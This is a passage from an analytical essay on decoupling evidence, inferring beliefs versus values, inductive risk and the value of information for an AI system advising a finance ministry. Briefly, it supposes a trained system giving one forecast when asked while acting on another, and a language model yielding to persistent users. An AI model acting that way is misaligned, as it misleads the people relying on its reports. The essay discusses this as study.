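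Evidence on the size of the effect is poor. Teruel-Gutiérrez and colleagues found slightly faster average growth in decoupling years (4.3%) than in other years (3.9%). This comparison is biased towards Aldred's view, because their definition of decoupling excludes any year in which GDP fell, so all the recessions are counted in the other years. By contrast, Requena-i-Mora and Brockington cite a study in which rich countries decoupled from materials only when growth was low.

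Research on planned contraction is thinner still. In 2024, Savin and van den Bergh reviewed 561 degrowth studies and judged that almost 90% offered opinions and that few used data or formal models. Van den Bergh defends a rival position, agrowth, but supporters of post-growth ideas also admit gaps. Van Eynde, Dillman and colleagues (2026), in *What is required for a post-growth model?*, cite a review that found 75 modelling studies, but say the field lacks a shared account of what such a model must contain. They want models that can distinguish a planned transition from a recession, since people often confuse the two. Parrique concedes that degrowth researchers have made little progress on how to bring degrowth about.

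Model results also tend to reflect their makers' assumptions. Van Eynde and colleagues report the criticism that mainstream climate models assume too much decoupling. Parrique cites a simulation by Ademe, France's environment agency, in which a frugal society's GDP shrinks for almost a decade and then grows again, ending 5.7% below the usual forecast in 2050. He warns that the later growth comes from assuming that productivity will keep rising.

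A rich country that deliberately reduced its output and kept good records would provide much better evidence than any of these models. No government has announced such a plan, so nobody can say when that evidence might become available.

Parrique thinks neither degrowth nor green growth is likely as things stand. In his view, degrowth would work but voters won't accept it. They would accept green growth, but it may not work. He also thinks the two camps agree on many practical measures, such as replacing flights with trains. A ministry could adopt those measures without deciding which camp is right.

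### Materials and wildlife

Wind and solar power can replace coal, but building a house takes materials however cleanly it is done. Parrique accuses supporters of green growth of a "carbon bias", meaning they assume that every other kind of environmental damage will follow the same path as carbon. His example is again Romania, where the use of materials grew by 88% between 1992 and 2021.

The standard measure is the material footprint, which counts the raw materials extracted anywhere in the world to supply what a country consumes. Older studies found almost no absolute decoupling by this measure. In 2020, Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies of emissions and resource use and found that relative decoupling was common but absolute decoupling was rare.

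Requena-i-Mora and Brockington have newer data, for 105 countries from 1970 to 2022. When they fitted a curve to each country separately, 25 seemed to have grown while using less material. But when they analysed all the countries together, they found that material use rose faster at higher incomes, with no sign of a peak. They also extended the British series back to 1875 and concluded that Britain's recent fall in material use looks like a temporary dip.

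The falling footprints in 25 countries are a real change from earlier findings, though the long British series is a reason not to conclude too much from ten years of decline. But even a series that starts in 1875 can't show that the latest fall is temporary. If Britain had begun a lasting decline around 2008, the data up to 2022 would look much the same. Belda and Requena-i-Mora have a more specific reason for doubt. They traced recent falls in several rich countries largely to the collapse of a housing boom. If they are right, footprints should rise again with the next boom. If most of the 25 countries go through a building boom and their footprints keep falling, the sceptics' case will be much weaker, and the data could show this by the mid-2030s.

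Weight is also a crude measure of damage. A tonne of gravel and a tonne of copper ore count the same, though one does far more harm. Fanning and Raworth, in a 2025 study that Parrique cites, measured damage more directly. They found that the median overshoot across six planetary boundaries that humanity had crossed grew from 75% in 2000 to 96% in 2022. The 38 richest countries, which include some of the most celebrated cases of decoupling, caused 44% of the pressure.

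For wildlife, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth*, a 2020 survey of the research, found ample evidence that no sustained absolute decoupling of resource use from economic growth had occurred. It also reports that richer economies tend to use more materials and energy, and to occupy more productive land or farm it more intensively. These findings concern pressures on species rather than species counts, and a population can keep shrinking for decades after its habitat stops shrinking. Researchers would have to agree on what to measure before they could set a date for a decisive test.

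### Income and life satisfaction

If extra income did nothing for people in rich countries, a ministry there would have much less to lose by restraining growth. Some evidence that it does little comes from the post-growth side of the argument. Kallis and colleagues reviewed the case for post-growth policies in 2025, and Van Eynde and colleagues cite several studies in which GDP above a certain level has little or even a negative association with wellbeing.

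At any given time, richer people usually report more satisfaction, and so do people in richer countries. The dispute is over what happens when everyone in a rich country gets richer together. If people judge their income against their neighbours', a rise that everybody shares may add very little.

It is hard to tell which side is right because their predictions differ so little over short periods. Suppose that each doubling of income adds 0.3 points to satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. At 2% growth, ten years add less than 0.09 points. A recession, a pandemic or a change in the wording of a survey can easily move the average by more than that. Incomes would take thirty-five years to double and add the full 0.3 points, and healthcare, inequality and much else would also change in that time. Following the same people for decades would help, as would comparing regions that grew at different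 speeds for reasons unrelated to how happy people were, but no result likely by 2035 would settle the question.

Jones and Klenow found that longer lives account for much of the recent gain in welfare, so the ministry could instead ask what the next increase in income would buy. Spending a billion dollars on hospitals may improve life in a country where spending it on larger cars would not.

### Which claims support a single credence

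A single credence is defensible when it is clear exactly what would make a claim true and independent methods agree about it. "Some large economies have cut their CO2 emissions while growing, even counting imports" meets both conditions, and a system could put it at 99%. It could also put the chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C throughout, with or without growth, at under 1%. Giving ministers a wide range on either claim would hide what researchers know.

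Only a range of probabilities is defensible for the claim that the world economy can grow by 2% a year while emissions fall fast enough for 2°C. Someone impressed by the fact that $d$ has never come close to 5.9%, and that pledges fall far short, might put the probability at 5%, while someone impressed by how often forecasters have underestimated solar power might put it at 40%. The evidence doesn't show that either is unreasonable. The ends of this range are also judgements, and the range for 10% growth should be much lower.

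The range for materials should be wider, because the newest data conflict with the older studies and there is no agreement on how fast is fast enough. For wildlife, a system would do better to describe the evidence than to attach a number to a claim that researchers haven't yet made precise. It should give a wide range, say 20% to 80%, for the probability that further growth makes people in rich countries more satisfied.

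A range can still rule out an option. Suppose the ministry defines fast decoupling by the 2°C limit and its system uses a range of 5% to 40%. In the worked example, push is then never the best option under the income standard, the environment standard or an equal mixture of the two. Across the whole range, hedge is best under the income standard and restrain is best under the environment standard.

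Those figures hold only for the 2°C limit. UNEP expects current policies to lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. If the ministry would accept 3°C, decoupling is probably already fast enough, and the system would report a credence above 50% based on the same studies.

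## Whether beliefs and values can be told apart

Suppose the ministry can only push or restrain, and two advisers, Ines and Emil, both recommend push. Ines uses the income standard and puts the chance of fast decoupling at 30%. Emil uses the environment standard and puts it at 90%. Nobody could tell them apart by their recommendations. Then both lower their estimates to 20% after seeing bad emissions figures. Ines still recommends push, which scores 52 points to restrain's 42 on her standard. Emil switches to restrain, which now scores 68 to push's 16 on his.

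Most of the five views require a system to keep credences and value standards separate. A programmer can easily store the two as separate numbers, but the system also has to work out what people believe and value, usually from what they say and do.

Emil's switch seems to show that his support for growth depended on a belief about decoupling. It is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Swapping probability for importance

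A third adviser, Petra, also recommends push. She gives fast decoupling only a 50% chance, but she thinks that if decoupling is slow, the climate is lost whatever the ministry does, so its choice of budget hardly matters in that case. She gives outcomes under fast decoupling nine times as much weight, relative to those under slow decoupling, as Emil does.

| Adviser | Credence in fast decoupling | Push: fast, slow | Restrain: fast, slow | Expected value of push | Expected value of restrain |
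|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | 90% | 80, 0 | 60, 70 | 72 | 61 |
| Petra | 50% | 144, 0 | 108, 14 | 72 | 61 |

Anyone's credences can be swapped for others in this way. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, sets out the general result. Let $\mu(s)$ be a person's credence in state $s$, and let $u_s(f_s)$ be the value to her of what option $f$ gives her in that state. Utility is state-dependent when the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. Take any other credences $\tilde\mu$ that give every state some chance, and rescale the utilities to compensate:

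$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_s \tilde\mu(s)\,\tilde u_s(f_s) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,u_s(f_s)$$

The new credences cancel, so every option keeps its expected value. Emil and Petra would make the same choice from any list of options.

Emil and Petra would also respond to evidence in the same way. Suppose a study reports a result that is four times as likely if decoupling is slow as if it is fast. Emil's credence in fast decoupling falls from 90% to 69% and Petra's from 50% to 20%, and both switch to restrain. Either would switch if the evidence against fast decoupling were stronger than about 2.6 to 1. Ines, at 30%, would need evidence stronger than 6 to 1, which is why the emissions figures separated her from Emil. By watching people respond to evidence, a system can learn how much it takes to change their minds, but it can't learn from this alone whether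 someone is hard to persuade because she is confident or because she has a lot at stake.

According to Tsakas, some theorists have considered this harmless because either description predicts the same choices. He replies that people want to know each other's beliefs for reasons besides predicting those choices. If the ministry is also planning flood defences, it needs to know whether its adviser thinks the chance of slow decoupling is 10% or 50%.

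### Betting on a spouse's recovery

Leonard Savage founded the standard theory for working out people's probabilities from their choices between bets. The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty with him in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published 1987). *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops Aumann's example. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and she would like his honest estimate before she agrees to it. If money would mean little to him without her, he may bet on her survival even though he expects her to die. Savage conceded that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

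Tsakas gives a version with numbers. A woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An analyst who assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers will conclude that she puts his chance of recovery at 90%. But a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, because they could spend it together. An employer who relied on the analyst's figure to decide whether to renew the husband's contract would make a bad mistake.

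One repair is to ask people what they would choose if the probabilities were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds a requirement that a person's actual preferences be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. Asking Emil and Petra to suppose that fast decoupling has a 50% chance separates them in the same way, because Emil then chooses restrain and Petra chooses push. Further questions would show that Emil switches at 78% and Petra at 28%.

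The system can then work out Emil's and Petra's actual credences. Emil's switching point is 78%, or odds of 3.5 to 1. He gives up push when the evidence against it is stronger than 2.57 to 1, so his present odds must be 3.5 × 2.57, which is 9 to 1, or 90%. The same calculation for Petra gives even odds.

*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the 1983 system relies on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer, though an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does. In practice, nobody can make Emil act on a probability he doesn't hold, so the system has to take his word for what he would do. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices.

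Tsakas tries to solve the problem with bets alone. Suppose the husband joins a trial in which he has an equal chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. His wife makes two bets on which he received. One counts only if he recovers, and the other only if he doesn't. Within each bet his health is fixed, so a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had. Say her bets imply a 20% chance of the placebo if he recovers and a 60% chance if he doesn't. Since the overall chance of the placebo is 50%, she must think he has a 25% chance of recovering. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of recovery with the placebo as 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. The placebo doesn't affect his health, so 10% was also her credence in his recovery before the trial.

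The ministry could do something similar with a forecast of fast decoupling that has an even chance of being random noise. For each way decoupling might turn out, its advisers would bet on whether the forecast was genuine. But the ministry couldn't settle the bets until it knew how fast decoupling had been, perhaps a decade later. The method also assumes that the advisers don't care whether the forecast was genuine, and Tsakas acknowledges that assumptions of this kind can't be tested from their choices.

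### Inferring aims from conduct

Emil and Petra at least reason well. Real ministers also forget things, plan badly and act out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much harder this makes it to infer what someone wants. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores outcomes, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases. An observer sees only her behaviour $\pi$ and has to find a pair for which

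$$p(R) = \pi$$

Far too many combinations of goals and planning ability fit the same behaviour. Suppose a minister has raised growth in every budget. She may want growth and be good at getting it. She may want to restrain growth and be so bad at planning that she always achieves the opposite. Or she may want nothing in particular and be repeating what her predecessor did. More observations won't help, because each explanation fits everything she would ever do.

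Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't work here, because a minister who is perfectly bad at pursuing the opposite aim takes hardly any more code to describe than one who is good at pursuing her own. They also argue that a realistic account of a person, including her biases, is more complicated than the absurd ones. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. Assistance games include one such assumption, that people are roughly rational.

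People often agree in how they interpret each other, so they must share many of these assumptions. Language models probably pick up many of them from human writing, which would explain why they can guess sensibly at what a minister wants. But the assumptions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. A model trained on partisan writing might assume that a politician who opposes a carbon tax doesn't care about the climate, when she may only doubt that the tax would work.

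Developers face the same ambiguity when they train the ministry's system. If they reward it for recommending push in a thousand practice budgets, it might learn either that decoupling is fast or that income matters most, and its recommendations could be identical in both cases. Asking it to forecast emissions for the flood defences would reveal the difference, because a system that had learned that decoupling is fast would forecast too little flooding. Testing a system's forecasts separately from its recommendations is therefore worthwhile, though a system could still learn to give one forecast when asked and act on another.

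John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values concern things in their own model of the world, many of which they infer and never observe. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world there is a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world the same as a similar one without a genocide. An AI that relied on his ranking would wrongly conclude that he doesn't care about the genocide.

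A minister who compares budgets by their summary tables could mislead her AI system about what she values if the tables leave out a poisoned river. Adding the river to the tables wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose she wants a healthy lake and pictures clear water. Acid rain can make a lake clear by killing most of what lives in it. If the system corrects her belief that clear water means a healthy lake, it still has to find out what she wants instead. Its model of the lake may contain hundreds of chemical and biological measurements, none of them labelled "health". She may never have thought about which of them matter to her, so her values may not be fully settled until she has better beliefs.

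### Whether scientists can leave values out

A system might avoid these difficulties by taking its facts from science and its values from elsewhere. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether science can supply facts that are free of value judgments.

In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as scientists. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a medicine contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. If push and restrain are the only options, the probability of fast decoupling must reach 7% to be high enough to act on by the income standard,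 and 78% by the environment standard. A scientific panel that simply announces that decoupling will be fast enough has used a threshold like these, perhaps without noticing.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He added that a scientist can't choose the right threshold, because people will use the same result for many purposes. Evidence that a vaccine is safe might be good enough for treating animals but not children. On Jeffrey's view, the panel should say "50%" and leave the thresholds to the ministry.

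Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Jeffrey denied this, since a person can have a credence without accepting any claim about it. In 2000 Heather Douglas made the more practical objection that scientists have to make many judgements before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour risks needless regulation, while not counting it risks leaving people exposed. Douglas thinks that values can properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that a scientist must never treat wanting a result as a reason to believe it.

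Much of the evidence on decoupling can be read either way. For example, researchers can disagree about whether Irish growth should include money that multinationals only pass through the country. Suppose a system starts with a 50% probability that decoupling is fast, then reads five independent studies, each strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of four. Two clearly favour fast decoupling, two clearly favour slow, and the fifth depends on which measure of growth is right. The system will report 80% if it counts the fifth study as favouring fast decoupling, and 20% if it counts it as favouring slow. A minister who applies the environment standard would push growth on the first figure and restrain it on the second, without knowing that the choice of measure had decided her policy.

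When there is a fact to find about which measure is right, the system can treat it as one more uncertain fact and average over the possibilities, as Jeffrey could suggest. But whether Irish growth "really" includes the multinationals' money depends partly on what the minister wants to know. It is better to report all the results, 80% on one measure and 20% on the other, and to say what the difference depends on. An AI system can do this more easily than a human team can. Even so, ten such choices with two options each produce 1,024 versions of the analysis, and no minister will read them all. The system has to select a few, and its selection can again favour one side.

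### What researchers think about growth

If values affect judgements like these, researchers' views on growth should vary with their values as well as the evidence. Drews (2016) tested this in *Public and Scientific Opinion on Climate Policy, Economic Growth and the Environment* with a 2015 survey of 814 researchers. Asked what rich countries should do, 42% chose green growth, 31% agrowth and 17% degrowth, and fewer than 1% wanted growth whatever its environmental impact. Most economists, including environmental economists, chose green growth. Ecological economists, other environmental social scientists and natural scientists were more divided.

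Drews also asked for responses to 16 statements about growth. Political orientation predicted the responses to all 16, even after he controlled for research field, and it was usually the strongest predictor. One statement was a value judgement, that making incomes more equal should have priority over growth. Another was a factual claim, that growth makes people care more about the environment by raising their incomes. Politics, field and the other characteristics he measured explained about 26% of the variation in responses to each. If researchers had kept their values out of factual questions, those characteristics should have explained much less of the variation for the factual claim.

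The evidence had some influence on people's answers. Asked whether the world economy could keep growing and still meet the 2°C target, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely and only 19% likely or very likely. The same characteristics explained just 7% of the variation in these answers, perhaps because the question stated how fast emissions had fallen and how fast they would need to fall. Political orientation still made a difference, although the thesis's text and table give opposite directions for it.

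Researchers most often attributed the disagreement to values. Of the 573 who gave a reason, 31% mentioned ideology, values or worldviews, and 15% mentioned disciplines. The published version, Drews and van den Bergh's *Scientists’ views on economic growth versus the environment* (2017), interprets the correlation with political orientation as support for their explanation.

A correlation doesn't show that values distort beliefs, because someone who becomes convinced that growth is destroying the climate may move to the left as a result. People also choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. Only 12% of the invited researchers took part, and Drews acknowledges that those unhappy with mainstream economics may have been more likely to respond.

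*Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers*, a later survey by King, Savin and Drews, found a similar division. Savin and King (2023) report in *Idea of green growth losing traction among climate policy researchers* that 73% of the survey's 789 respondents held views in line with agrowth or degrowth. Economists and engineers favoured green growth most. This 73% is not comparable with the 48% who chose agrowth or degrowth in 2015, because the 2023 survey covered only people who had published on climate policy, while the earlier one included many general economists.

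Savin and King also found that researchers from richer countries were more sceptical of green growth, while over half of those from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supported it. This pattern could reflect bias, but it could also be reasonable, because a researcher in a poor country sees every day what extra income can buy and may have better evidence about its value than a colleague in a rich one.

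An AI system that takes its credence from experts therefore has to be careful about which experts it counts. Suppose economists put the chance of fast decoupling at 80% on average and ecological economists put it at 20%. A system that weights the two groups equally gets 50%, while one that has read three economists for every ecological economist gets 65%. By the environment standard, the best of the three options is restrain at 50% but hedge at 65%, so the sizes of the two academic fields would determine the policy. The system would do better to examine each group's reasons and give extra weight to claims that people with different values accept. For example, about 80% of Drews's respondents agreed that GDP is a flawed measure of welfare, with little difference between research fields.

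The labels "green growth" and "degrowth" are a poor guide to what their supporters believe. *Reimagining Growth Futures* (2025) compared the two camps along nine dimensions and found substantial disagreement within each, as well as agreement between them. An AI system that learns a minister supports green growth should still ask her why.

### Conditional questions

The obvious question, "Would you still want growth if emissions did not fall?", doesn't distinguish Ines from Emil in the worked example. Both would say no, because restrain beats push by either standard when decoupling is slow. The system learns only that neither wants growth for its own sake, which is still worth knowing.

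Adding the third option makes the question much more useful. If decoupling turned out to be slow, Ines would choose to cap emissions and keep promoting growth, since hedge scores 60 by her standard and restrain scores 45. Emil would hold growth back, since restrain scores 70 by his standard and hedge scores 50. Because both are answering under the same assumed facts, any difference in their answers must come from their values. The system can also ask what they would want if emissions fell as fast as anyone hoped. Someone who would still restrain growth in that case has an objection that studies of decoupling can't resolve, perhaps that more consumption doesn't make people happier.

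These questions would not separate Emil from Petra, who rank the options in the same order once the facts are known. To tell them apart, the system needs to ask questions with hypothetical probabilities, such as "What would you choose if the chance were 50%?" It should also ask each of them how likely they think fast decoupling is. If someone's stated credence doesn't match the one her other answers imply, the system can show her the mismatch and ask which answer she wants to change.

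Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a minister who can't decide should ask whether the choice would still be hard if she knew all the relevant facts and values. If knowing the facts would be enough, she needs better forecasts. If she would also have to know a value, such as how much nature matters, she needs time to think, or a debate in parliament. Goodman argues that if the choice would still be hard, the options are "on a par", meaning that they are incommensurable, like those of Sartre's student, but still comparable. In that case an AI can't find the answer for her, and she has to commit herself to one of the options.

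Poorly worded questions can obscure the difference between beliefs and values. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes in language models, lists several statements under the heading "cognition". One is that the industrialised world has long since reached the natural limits to growth, which is mainly a factual claim. Another is that people should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment, which is mainly a value judgement. Emil could reject the first and accept the second, and someone with the opposite views could get the same total score.

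People may also answer hypothetical questions badly. A minister who is sure that decoupling will be fast may refuse to imagine otherwise, or may give the answer she thinks her party would like. If the system still can't tell whether she reasons like Emil or Petra, it can prepare this year's budget, because both would make the same choice. It should not use her support for growth as evidence about how high to build the flood defences.

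## When more evidence is worth waiting for

A minister who is clear about her values and credences still has to decide whether to act now or learn more first. The value of information is the expected score of her best choice after learning something, minus the expected score of her best choice without learning it. *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with inventing the theory in 1966, though *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites similar measures from 1959 and 1961.

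If the ministry gives fast decoupling a 50% chance and weighs the income and environment standards equally, its best option is to hedge. The table shows how much better it could expect to do by learning something before it chose.

| What the ministry learns first | Expected score | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.25 | 0 |
| Which value standard is right | 67.5 | 1.25 |
| The result of a study that is right 80% of the time | 67.75 | 1.5 |
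| How fast decoupling will be | 73.75 | 7.5 |
| Both the speed and the standard | 77.5 | 11.25 |

If the ministry learns that decoupling will be fast, it can push and score 90 instead of the 77.5 it would get by hedging, a gain of 12.5. If it learns that decoupling will be slow, it can restrain and score 57.5 instead of 55, a gain of 2.5. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average gain is 7.5, and most of it comes from the chance that decoupling will be fast.

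Learning which standard is right is worth much less. If the income standard is right, push and hedge tie at 70, so the ministry gains nothing by switching. If the environment standard is right, restrain beats hedge by 65 to 62.5. That gain of 2.5 has a one-half chance of occurring, so the expected gain is 1.25.

Learning both how fast decoupling is and which standard is right is worth more than the sum of their separate values, because each answer makes the other more useful. A ministry that knows only that decoupling is slow will restrain, which scores 70 by the environment standard but 45 by the income standard. If it also learns that the income standard is right, it can hedge and score 60. This 15-point gain has a one-in-four chance of occurring, so it is worth 3.75 points on average, three times what learning the standard is worth alone.

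The study is worth only a fifth as much as certainty. If it favours fast decoupling, the credence in fast decoupling rises to 80%, and push beats hedge by 3 points. If it favours slow decoupling, that credence falls to 20%, and hedge is still the best option. The study therefore changes the choice half the time and gains 3 points when it does. If it were right less than about 74% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because neither result would change the choice.

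But two such studies can be valuable together. If two independent studies are each right 70% of the time, either alone is worth nothing. If both favour fast decoupling, however, the credence rises to 84% and the ministry should push, so the pair is worth about 1.5. A system that judged studies one at a time would never read the first. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes the same criticism of rules that look only one step ahead. It also points out that an AI agent should never expect its credence to rise or fall on average. The ministry's credence is 50% before the 80% study and either 80% or 20% afterwards, which averages 50%, so the gain comes entirely from making a better choice.

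### Why free evidence can't hurt on average

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximises expected value and updates by Bayes' rule never lowers its expected score by collecting free evidence before it chooses. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had anticipated Good's argument in 1931. The 80% study shows why it holds:

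| Option | Score if the study favours fast | Score if the study favours slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 76 | 34 | 55 |
| Hedge | 73 | 59.5 | 66.25 |
| Restrain | 47.5 | 55 | 51.25 |

Without the study, the ministry has to choose one row, and the best row averages 66.25. With the study, it can take the best number in each column, and 76 and 59.5 average 67.75. No single row can do better than that, because no row contains a number larger than the best in its column. In general,

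$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

where $f(j,k)$ is the probability of result $k$ multiplied by the expected value of option $j$ given that result. The two sides are equal when one option is best whatever the result.

The theorem concerns averages, so a particular result can still lower the expected score. If the study supports slow decoupling, the ministry's expected score falls from 66.25 to 59.5. The evidence must also be free, meaning that learning it doesn't change how good the outcomes are. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives the example of a friend who offers to reveal how a novel ends, which could spoil the book.

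The theorem also covers only one agent deciding alone. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 1971 result that traders can be worse off if everyone learns an outcome before they trade. For example, two regions that don't know which of them will flood can agree to share the cost, but if a public map had already shown which one would flood, the other would have no reason to agree.

### When an agent would pay not to know

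Good's proof assumes precise credences. In 2008, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld described agents with sets of credences who would pay to avoid free evidence, and Bradley and Steele explain how this can happen. Ten black marbles and ten white ones are split between two urns, ten in each, but nobody knows how the colours are divided. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly one half however the marbles are divided, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

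Now suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin picked. It knows nothing about that urn's contents, so its probability of black spreads from one half to the whole range between 0 and 1, an effect called dilation. An agent that judges each option by the lowest expected value in its range will then refuse the bet whichever urn the coin picked, and end up with 0. If it foresees this, it will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

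The ministry's system could behave in the same way. Suppose it puts the chance of fast decoupling at exactly 80%, which makes push worth 76 points and hedge 73. Two rival battery technologies are equally likely to win the market, and the system has no idea which would help decoupling more. Once it learns the winner, its credence could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. At 60%, hedge is worth 68.5 and push 62, so a worst-case rule switches the system to hedge whichever technology wins. The system would therefore give up almost 3 points to avoid learning the winner.

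Bradley and Steele defend a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another has a higher expected value according to every credence in the set. They picture the set as a committee. Each member knows from Good's theorem that learning would help if she alone made the later decision. But the whole committee makes it, and may choose either what she would have chosen or something she thinks is wrong, so she can't be sure whether learning is better or worse. Under this rule, it is always permissible to accept free evidence, but it is sometimes also permissible to pay to avoid it. Bradley and Steele argue that no rule for imprecise credences can do better.

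The rule that permits any option that is best according to at least one credence has the same property, which is a good reason for designers to prefer it to a worst-case rule. They can then add an instruction to take free evidence whenever the rule allows it.

### Evidence about values

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to moral information, meaning any argument, intuition or experience that should change someone's credence in a basic moral claim. In their example, a foundation has $10 million to give away. Each $100 could buy a year of healthy life for someone at risk of malaria or move 3,800 hens from cages to cage-free barns. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that moving the hens has no moral value, and gives 1% credence to the view that moving one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year.

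On her present credences, the malaria grant is worth 100,000 human years and the hen grant 38,000, so she should fund malaria work. But if the hens matter, the hen grant is worth 3.8 million years. Learning the truth therefore has a 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million years, or 37,000 on average. Gaining 37,000 years through the malaria grant would cost $3.7 million, so she should be willing to pay up to that amount for certainty.

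Moral certainty isn't available, so MacAskill and colleagues repeat the calculation for less reliable sources. If the weight of philosophical opinion is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria work whatever the philosophers concluded. They add that governments and foundations almost never spend money on this kind of evidence.

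These large sums depend on a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes, a combination that produces fanatical verdicts elsewhere. Moral information can have substantial value without such a theory. In the worked example, learning the right standard is worth 1.25 points at a 50% credence in fast decoupling, but 6.5 points at 20%. At 20%, learning the speed of decoupling is worth 4.5 points. A ministry that thinks decoupling will probably be slow may therefore have more reason to fund a citizens' assembly on how to weigh income against nature than to fund another emissions study.

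MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating how much someone would learn from studying ethics by looking at how often past study changed her mind. They acknowledge the objection that frequent changes might be a sign of overconfidence. The measure would be especially unreliable for a language model that gives way to persistent users, because it would overstate how much the model learns. If a system's designers haven't settled what would count as evidence about values, moral information is worth nothing to the system, however uncertain the system seems.

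### Choices the ministry can't undo

Evidence usually takes time to arrive, and the ministry has to act in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher analysed such a decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry the same year. A government can preserve wilderness now and build on it later, but it can't restore wilderness once it has built there. Preservation is therefore worth more if the government expects to learn how valuable the wilderness is. The OECD calls this extra worth *quasi-option value* and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

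Suppose the ministry plans for two equal periods. It is 80% confident that decoupling is fast, and it gives the standards equal weight. Between the periods, it will learn how fast decoupling is.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, with no way back | 76 | 76 | 152 |
| Hedge, then choose with the facts | 73 | 83.5 | 156.5 |
| Push, then choose with the facts | 76 | 83.5 | 159.5 |

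The figure of 83.5 is the expected score from an 80% chance of scoring 90 with push and a 20% chance of scoring 57.5 with restrain. If the ministry can't undo push, the prospect of learning more is a reason to hedge first, even though push is better in the first period. If it can undo push, it should push first and change course if the news is bad.

The case for hedging first also depends on the chance to learn. If the ministry would never learn the facts, hedging first and then pushing would total 149, less than the 152 from pushing throughout. The OECD's account likewise requires all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. When all three are present, the credence needed to justify an irreversible push rises from 74% to about 85%.

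*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that, in Arrow and Fisher's model, the value of keeping an option open differs from the value of information in the whole problem. If a ministry hedges in the first period, it gains 7.5 points in the second from learning the facts. But without any prospect of learning, it would have pushed and scored 152, so the prospect raises its best total by only 4.5. Hanemann also found that some conclusions change when a planner can choose any amount of development instead of all or nothing. Most budgets allow this kind of choice, since a ministry can promote growth a little more or a little less.

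This argument supports whichever policy keeps more options open, though people often use it to support environmental caution. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, for instance when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. A government that closes its steelworks may not be able to reopen them. At a credence of 5% in fast decoupling, restraining is the best option for a single period. But if the ministry can't undo it, hedging first scores higher than restraining for both periods (115.25 versus 113.75).

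The argument also assumes that the ministry will learn the facts whatever it does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. If the ministry could find out how fast decoupling is only by promoting growth and watching the result, it would learn nothing by hedging first. It would then do better to promote growth at 80%, even if it could not reverse the decision.

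### The case against waiting

"Wait for more evidence" is incomplete advice unless it specifies a policy for the meantime. Most governments continue existing policy by default, and that policy is often closer to push than to hedge. At a credence of 50%, a ministry that keeps pushing while it waits scores 55 in each period instead of 66.25, and it may do the irreversible damage that waiting was supposed to prevent.

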